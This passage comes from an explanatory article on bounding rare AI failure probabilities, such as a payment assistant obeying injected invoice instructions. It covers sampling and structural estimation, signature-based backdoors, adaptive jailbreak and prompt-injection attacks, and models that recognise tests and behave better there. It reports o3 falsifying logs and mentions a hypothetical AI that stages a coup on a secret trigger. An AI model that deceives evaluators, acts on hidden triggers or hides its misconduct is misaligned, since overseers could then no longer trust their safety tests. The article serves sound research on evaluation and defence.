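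The second stage uses only the trained network and never runs the tested system. The network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so an optimization program can search for all its dominating points. The program finds the most probable input outside the safe region, removes the part of the space that this point accounts for, and repeats the search on the rest.

The tester could skip the network and use the rectangles directly, but the edge of their union has many corners. In the two-dimensional example, using the rectangles produced 64 dominating points, while using the network produced 2. The extra points make the importance sampling less precise.

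An ordinary efficiency guarantee requires the estimate μ̂ to be within a fraction ε of μ, in either direction, with probability at least 1−δ. Arief, Huang and colleagues replace it with a "relaxed efficiency certificate", which limits only underestimates:

P( μ̂ < (1−ε)·μ ) ≤ δ.

The value μ̂/(1−ε) is an upper limit on μ at confidence 1−δ, and the number of samples needed may grow only as a power of log(1/μ). The logarithm keeps that number manageable even when failures are extremely rare. When μ falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻²⁴, log(1/μ) triples, while the number of tests that plain sampling needs grows by a factor of 10¹⁶. The certificate describes how the number of samples grows but does not give the number for a particular system.

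In the two-dimensional example, with 10,000 first-stage and 20,000 second-stage samples, the upper limit was always above the true probability, even though the first-stage samples came from the single bell curve that had missed one of the two dominating points. The region that this curve rarely sampled contained few clean tests, so the method counted most of it as failing. Limits from the rectangles alone were also valid, but up to two orders of magnitude higher.

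The second experiment simulated a car that follows another for a minute. Fifteen random numbers set the leading car's acceleration, one every four seconds, and a standard driving model controlled the follower. Plain sampling produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Arief, Huang and colleagues report that their method takes about 400 seconds and 1,000 simulation runs to assess whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of about 1%. They put the time for plain sampling at 3.7 months. They had no reference value for this experiment, and they describe the driving task as only close to monotone, so their guarantee does not strictly apply.

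The limit can be very loose when an input consists of many numbers. The theorem on how much safe territory the method wrongly counts as failing has a term that shrinks only with the d-th root of the number of first-stage samples, where d is how many numbers describe an input. When d is 15, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

The method also assumes that the same input always leads to the same outcome, and that the inputs follow a bell curve, a mixture of bell curves or another distribution without heavy tails. In a longer version of the paper, Arief and colleagues define a black-box problem as one where the tester doesn't know the system but knows the input distribution and can change it. None of these conditions holds for the assistant. Its inputs are texts, which have no natural order from mild to extreme. The assistant may reject an invoice that repeats a hidden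 instruction ten times but obey one that mentions it once, politely, so passing the cruder test doesn't show that it would pass the subtler one. For systems that are not monotone, Arief, Huang and colleagues suggest learning a new description of the inputs that makes the system monotone, but they leave this to future work.

### Triggers that nobody can find

Some failures occur only on inputs that no practical sampler can produce, however well its designers understand the system. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, recalls an example of Paul Christiano's. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. An AI system could behave well until it reads the two primes and then attempt a coup. The system can easily check the primes by multiplying them, but a tester cannot produce them.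 A random string of 1,024 binary digits would match one of them about once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts. The trigger could also be a collision in a hash function, which reduces any text to a short code. A collision is a pair of different texts with the same code, and for a good hash function it is easy to verify but infeasible to find.

In this example, a correct bound on μ can still give false comfort. As long as nobody knows the primes, the trigger has practically no chance of occurring under P. Once someone publishes them, P changes, and every copy of the system may read them on the same day. The tester can't usefully guess where the failures lie, because the guess would have to give noticeable probability to a string that nobody can write down.

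A dishonest developer can also build in failures that are triggered with a secret key. The first construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The developer adds a signature check to a finished model. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the developer wants. On all other inputs, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. If a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a trillion tests have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding such an input.

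Unlike the RSA trigger, this one can occur in deployment from the first day. Whoever holds the key decides how often it occurs. If that person sends 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's requests, and each one makes the assistant pay, then u is 1 in 100,000 regardless of the test results.

The first construction requires a secure signature scheme. Most experts believe such schemes exist, and internet security relies on them, but nobody has proved it. The construction also hides the trigger only from testers who can't see the model's inner workings, because someone who can see them may notice the signature check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a second construction that hides the trigger even from people who can see them, but they prove this only for simple kinds of model, under the further assumption that a particular learning problem is hard. Both constructions need a developer who plants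 the trigger deliberately, and Christiano's example needs a system that is able and inclined to wait, so none of these results implies that the accidental failures of an honestly trained system are equally hard to find.

The restricted access described earlier limits the damage even from triggers like these, because a perfectly signed message cannot make the assistant pay while the assistant has no access to the payment system.

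### Estimating the risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center's structural approach needs no failing input, so it might expose a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave, though perhaps too rarely for any sample to contain a case. The center argues that a rough estimate of the failure probability would be enough to expose it, because a harmless system is far less likely to cause a catastrophe by accident.

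In the simplest version, the tester joins the system to a program that judges its outputs, forming one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The tester describes the inputs by a normal distribution with a given mean and covariance (the way the numbers vary together). From these, the tester calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's activations and treats those activations as normally distributed too. The tester repeats this layer by layer, without running any actual input through the network, and the last layer gives the probability of a catastrophe.

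The center itself calls this version fundamentally flawed, because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h of the input and stores the answer, and the second layer computes h again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability that the network outputs 1 is 1. A layer-by-layer estimate that cannot track h treats the two answers as independent coin flips and gives a probability of one half.

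Accurate estimates are also infeasible in general, because the problem is at least as hard as any in the class NP, which contains many problems with no known fast solution. The center uses logical formulas made of many clauses to illustrate the kind of estimate it hopes for instead. If each clause holds for 7/8 of all settings of the variables, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate that a formula with 100 clauses holds for (7/8)¹⁰⁰ of the settings, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate is reasonable for a formula chosen at random, but far too low if someone chose the formula because many settings satisfy it. Training selects a neural network in a similar way, so the center wants the estimate to use the same information that the training process used.

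The center's methods, including QLD, had not outperformed importance sampling by the end of 2024. *Low Probability Estimation* counts QLD's failure to do so as a negative result and raises a more basic objection. Suppose a system misbehaves only on messages that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled messages. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 of a trillion messages. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write, and the system's weights may contain no information about that. The center usually replies that an estimate only has to reflect as much as the system itself "knows", but the post's author could not explain what this standard means even after spending a year there.

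The same objection applies to Christiano's trigger. Even a perfect structural estimate would give the two primes an extremely low probability, and training the system to reduce that probability would hardly change its plan. According to the post, the center accepts that this case needs more sophisticated methods, which nobody has yet proposed.

### Progress since 2024

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a more measurable goal, which the center adopted in 2025. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network and any tolerance ε, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can estimate the average output as accurately as 1/ε² random samples, in about the same computing time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. The algorithm has to deduce its answer from the structure instead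 of generalizing from examples, although the center has no formal definition of this requirement.

The gain could be very large when a catastrophe requires several independent conditions, as in the center's earlier example of 20 features. If there are three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, about three million samples would be enough, compared with about 10¹⁸ for plain sampling.

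An incomplete explanation can cause the same silent error as an incomplete sampler. The center describes an algorithm whose explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0. The algorithm then checks 100 inputs of n binary digits, and the network outputs 1 for all of them. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1, but the center's algorithm should return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in its explanation connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the explanation omits the mechanism behind the newsletter payments, the estimate will also omit nearly all of those payments.

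The first published success concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve. Their algorithm extends the layer-by-layer method by also tracking higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For a fixed number of layers and strict enough error targets, they prove that the algorithm takes less computing time than plain sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions, and the accuracy is an average over random networks, so it gives no confidence level for any particular network.

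They also tested the algorithm on rare events, in which a value in the last hidden layer exceeded a threshold, using networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, which are nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer, or about 1.8 in a million, its typical error was below 30%. It outperformed plain sampling and three other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

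The advantage depends on the shape of the network. For networks with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as plain sampling at estimating the average output. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling. Hilton has announced a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

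The main gap for a safety test is that the method relies on random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the algorithm drops high-order cumulants to save time. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record the important ones during training, but has not yet shown how. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the center would consider merely matching random sampling a major research breakthrough.

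## Does the bound survive attackers who adapt and systems that recognise tests?

The bounds so far assume a fixed deployment distribution P. But someone who finds a message that makes the assistant pay will send it again and may share it, which changes P.

The zero-failure bound tolerates some change. A run of N clean draws from Q limits q, the chance that a draw from Q ends in a failure, to ln(1/δ)/N, whatever P is. P enters the proof only afterwards, through the requirement that Q(x) be at least k·P(x) on every failing input. The same test therefore certifies every deployment distribution P′ for which

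k·P′(x) ≤ Q(x) on every input x that can cause a failure.

The failure probability μ′ under any such P′ is at most ln(1/δ)/(kN). These limits all follow from a single limit on q, so they hold simultaneously at confidence 1−δ, even if attackers choose P′ after reading the test report.

If attackers make failing inputs up to t times as common as they were under P, the factor drops from k to k/t and the bound becomes

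μ′ ≤ t·ln(1/δ) / (kN).

With k = 10,000 and 30,000 clean tests, a tenfold increase raises the limit from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. A tester who expects such an increase can make up for it by running ten times as many tests.

### When one working attack spreads

Suppose the assistant fails on only one message, which occurs once in a billion requests. The sampler draws it 10,000 times as often, or once in 100,000 tests, so 30,000 tests have a 74% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the tester reports that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100 million, which is correct at the time. Later, the person who wrote the message posts it on a forum, and its frequency rises to 1 in 10,000 requests, which is far above the reported limit.

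| | Before the message spreads | After it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the message in use | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sampler's oversampling ratio for it | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Limit on μ from 30,000 clean tests | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected thefts in a billion requests | 1 | 100,000 |
| Attack share | 1 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

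Here t is 100,000, which more than cancels the benefit of oversampling. A better sampler could not have prevented this. If a message makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, a sampler can oversample it by a factor of 10,000 only by drawing nothing else, and nobody knows beforehand which message will spread.

A sound guess with a grain of truth gives more protection. If the assistant always responds to the same input in the same way, a long enough run of tests without a failure supports the conclusion that no input that can occur under P causes one. Changes in how often those inputs occur then do no harm. But attackers also write messages that had no chance of occurring under the old P, which the conclusion does not cover. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may search for failures with more resources than the developer used, and that people often defeat a model's safety training shortly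 after its release.

### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences for language models. Some defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, like those in the assistant's invoices). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually measured on fixed collections of known attacks or with automated searches not tailored to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

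Prompt injections from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, while adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against both. For a third defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed against 71% of adapted attacks. A tester who took μ_A, the chance that an attack succeeds, from the fixed sets would have underestimated it by a factor of about 50 to 95.

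These figures describe what a determined attacker can achieve with ample computing power, not the chance that a single message from an ordinary attacker succeeds. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not study how much effort that takes. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed and each defence faced whichever attack seemed most promising against it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

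Their results also bear on who should do the sampling. They ran a public competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tasks, the participants collectively succeeded on every task, while automated search succeeded on 69%. Under the two-group bound, a tester can use a red team's attacks if they succeed at least as often as those of real attackers. Automated search succeeded less often than the participants did, so it does not meet that condition.

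A very low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a system will withstand attackers who adapt. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. An adversary trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it in 97% of games. At the time, FAR.AI knew of no learned system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

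Some defences at least make attacks expensive, such as the Anthropic classifier described earlier, in which the red team rarely found a serious vulnerability.

### Limiting attempts, retesting and dated claims

The maker can limit how many attempts attackers get. Suppose each new attempt is no more likely to succeed than a draw from the red team's Q, whatever the attackers have learned so far. After 30,000 attack tests without a failure, the chance of success per attempt is at most 1 in 10,000. If the maker closes an account after 100 suspicious messages, its owner has at most a 1% chance of success. But 10,000 accounts can make a million attempts, with up to 100 expected successes, so the maker has to limit total attempts across all attackers.

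Each success can also lead to many thefts. At an attack share of 1 in 100,000, the assistant's billion requests include 10,000 attacks, so the expected number of successful discoveries is at most one. If attackers can use each discovery up to 500 times before the maker blocks it, the expected number of thefts is at most 500. A faster response therefore reduces the expected loss as much as a proportional increase in clean tests.

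A limit on attempts does not restrict an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the system. One common automated method uses 256,000 queries to build a single attack, according to figures in Nasr and colleagues' paper. A live service could block that many queries from one user, but it has no control over queries run on the attacker's own computer.

Another response is to monitor the attack share and retest when it rises. In the forum example, the attack share rises only 11-fold while thefts rise 100,000-fold, because nearly all attackers switch to the message that works. Multiplying the old limit by 11 gives about 1 in 9 million, but the true failure probability is now 1 in 10,000. The maker also needs to watch for thefts and for individual messages that suddenly become common.

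By the rule of three, a random sample of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of including the shared attack. If the assistant receives a million requests a day, a daily check of this size will probably catch the attack on its first day, after up to 100 thefts. Before the message spread, the same check would almost never have found it.

If the maker retests every month for three years, the correction for repeated rounds raises the number of clean tests needed each month from 30,000 to about 66,000. The maker must also add the new attacks to the sampler, since the old test does not cover them.

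The maker can also limit the claim to a fixed period, for example, "For the next 30 days, if no failing message becomes more than ten times as common, the failure probability is at most 1 in 10 million." At a million requests a day, this allows for up to three expected thefts over the period. The condition is a forecast about attackers, and the tests provide no evidence for it. A shorter period makes the forecast more plausible and covers fewer requests, but a forum post sharing a failing message can break the condition within hours.

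Deployment also changes without any attackers. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during the deployment of one OpenAI model than between successive models. Some of this variation may have come from updates to the models' instructions. The researchers suggest using the most recent traffic for forecasts, and warn that new tools, world events and seasonal habits can change what users ask.

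### When the system can tell a test from real use

The proof also assumes that the system fails on a given input as often in a test as in use. A test of the assistant may differ from real use in ways unrelated to the attack. For example, the mailbox may hold only five messages, or the bank may have an obviously invented name. If the assistant detects such cues and refuses a payment it would have made in real use, the tester records no failure.

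Take all the draws from Q on which the system would fail in use, and let e be the share of them on which it behaves well in the test. The chance that a test shows a failure is then (1−e)·q, which is at least (1−e)·k·μ, so the bound becomes

μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / ((1−e)·k·N).

Recognising tests therefore divides the original bound by 1−e. With k = 10,000 and 30,000 clean tests, the limits are:

| Share e of failures that the system avoids in tests | 95% limit on μ |
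|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 2 in 100 million |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million |
| 99% | 1 in a million |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | none |

At 99.99%, oversampling no longer helps at all, because 30,000 ordinary tests that the system did not recognise would give the same limit.

The formula resembles the correction for a judge that misses failures, but e is much harder to measure. A tester can check a judge by planting known failures, but to measure e directly they would need examples of failures that the system commits in use and avoids in tests, which are the ones the test did not find. The share of all tests that the system recognises cannot replace e, because a system that recognises only 5% of tests can have an e of 100% if those 5% include every test on which it would otherwise fail.

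Oversampling itself gives a system evidence that it is being tested. On average, a failing input appears at least k·N·P(x) times in N tests and M·P(x) times in M real requests. If the assistant's maker runs 300,000 tests with k = 10,000 to show that at most one theft is expected in a billion requests, each failing input appears at least three times as often in the tests as in use. An assistant that knew these numbers could conclude from such an input that it was probably in a test. This breaks the bound only if something lets the assistant distinguish the test input from the real one. If the two are identical in every detail, the assistant would be equally suspicious in use and would behave well there too.

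A system could also pass tests without recognising them. The Alignment Research Center notes that a system might misbehave with a constant probability, low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to cause harm eventually. If the assistant steals on one request in a million, whatever the request, it has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 tests and will steal about 1,000 times in a billion requests. The formula is still correct, but k is at most 1 instead of 10,000, so the tests support a limit of only 1 in 10,000.

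### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. The copies' reasoning suggested that they relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

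This shows what a model can recognise when asked, but it may not consider the question unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also checked the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), 26.8% of transcripts mentioned being in a test of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The rate was 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% in real conversations.

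Such remarks can become more common without any training on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI examined a part of an earlier model's training that aimed only to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During this part, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model, o3, mentioned such a test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10–15% in behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, up from 1–3% for earlier models.

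Counting how often models remark that they are being tested may greatly underestimate how often they recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activations and written output of six open models. In every model, a simple measurement of the activations separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measurement hardly predicted which outputs did. The test and real prompts came from different collections, so the measurement may partly reflect differences in topic or style. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

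### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in use, in which case e is zero. The evidence varies by model and test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, reported that o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like an alignment test. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, these remarks causally affected how often it misbehaved.

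*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a finding by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

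An experiment of this kind gives a rough estimate of e. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally and in 4% when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, then e is about 75% and the bound should be four times as high. This estimate assumes that the suppression changes nothing else, and it cannot be made if no test fails in either condition. None of these studies measured e for failures as rare as the assistant's thefts.

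In other open models, adding or removing a remark about being tested has hardly changed the answers, possibly because the answer was already fixed. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety test 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its abilities than when it treated them as tests of its limits. If a system fails more often in tests than in use, the bound is still valid but higher than it needs to be. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

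Safety training makes e even harder to estimate. In a test where a model can falsify a log to hide readings above a permitted threshold, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of cases before its safety training and 0.7% afterwards. The share of cases in which it reasoned about hidden graders and monitors also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The training may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to stop writing such reasoning down, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. The value of e would be zero if the model had become honest, but 99.3% if it would still falsify the log as often as before in real use. In the second case, a bound calculated without allowing for e would be about 136 times too low.

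### Tests built from real traffic

More realistic tests should reduce e, but adding realistic details may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that a model's awareness of being tested depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Replaying recorded conversations solves much of this problem, because real users wrote the requests.

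When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer recorded messages again, separate copies of the model classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. The similarity of the two rates matters more than how low they are, because if the model is equally likely to take either kind of conversation for a test, there is no reason to expect it to behave differently in replays. But the 5.12% is an average over ordinary conversations, and inputs that cause failures may be so rare that the model could recognise all of them as tests in a replay without visibly changing that figure.

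Replays are harder when the model uses tools, because an unreleased assistant should not have access to real bank accounts. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original session, the project's files, past tool responses and read-only network services. A more capable system might detect differences that this judge missed.

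Plain replay does not oversample, so it will usually miss very rare failures. Filtering the log for suspicious requests raises k while keeping the users' own words. The effective factor is k·(1−e), so a filtered log with k = 5,000 and e = 10% gives 4,500, while invented attacks with k = 10,000 and e = 99% give only 100.

A log of past conversations contains only attacks that people have already tried, mostly against an earlier system. A red team can anticipate new attacks, but it usually has to place them in invented settings, which the system can more easily recognise as tests. One compromise is to insert the new attacks into recorded conversations, though the attacks may look out of place there.

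A log may also omit the conversations in which a system would be most likely to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model that behaves well mainly because it expects monitoring may misbehave where it expects none, for example where data retention is sensitive. OpenAI's replays exclude temporary chats, so they would not show how a model behaves in those chats if it took them as a sign that nobody would review its actions.
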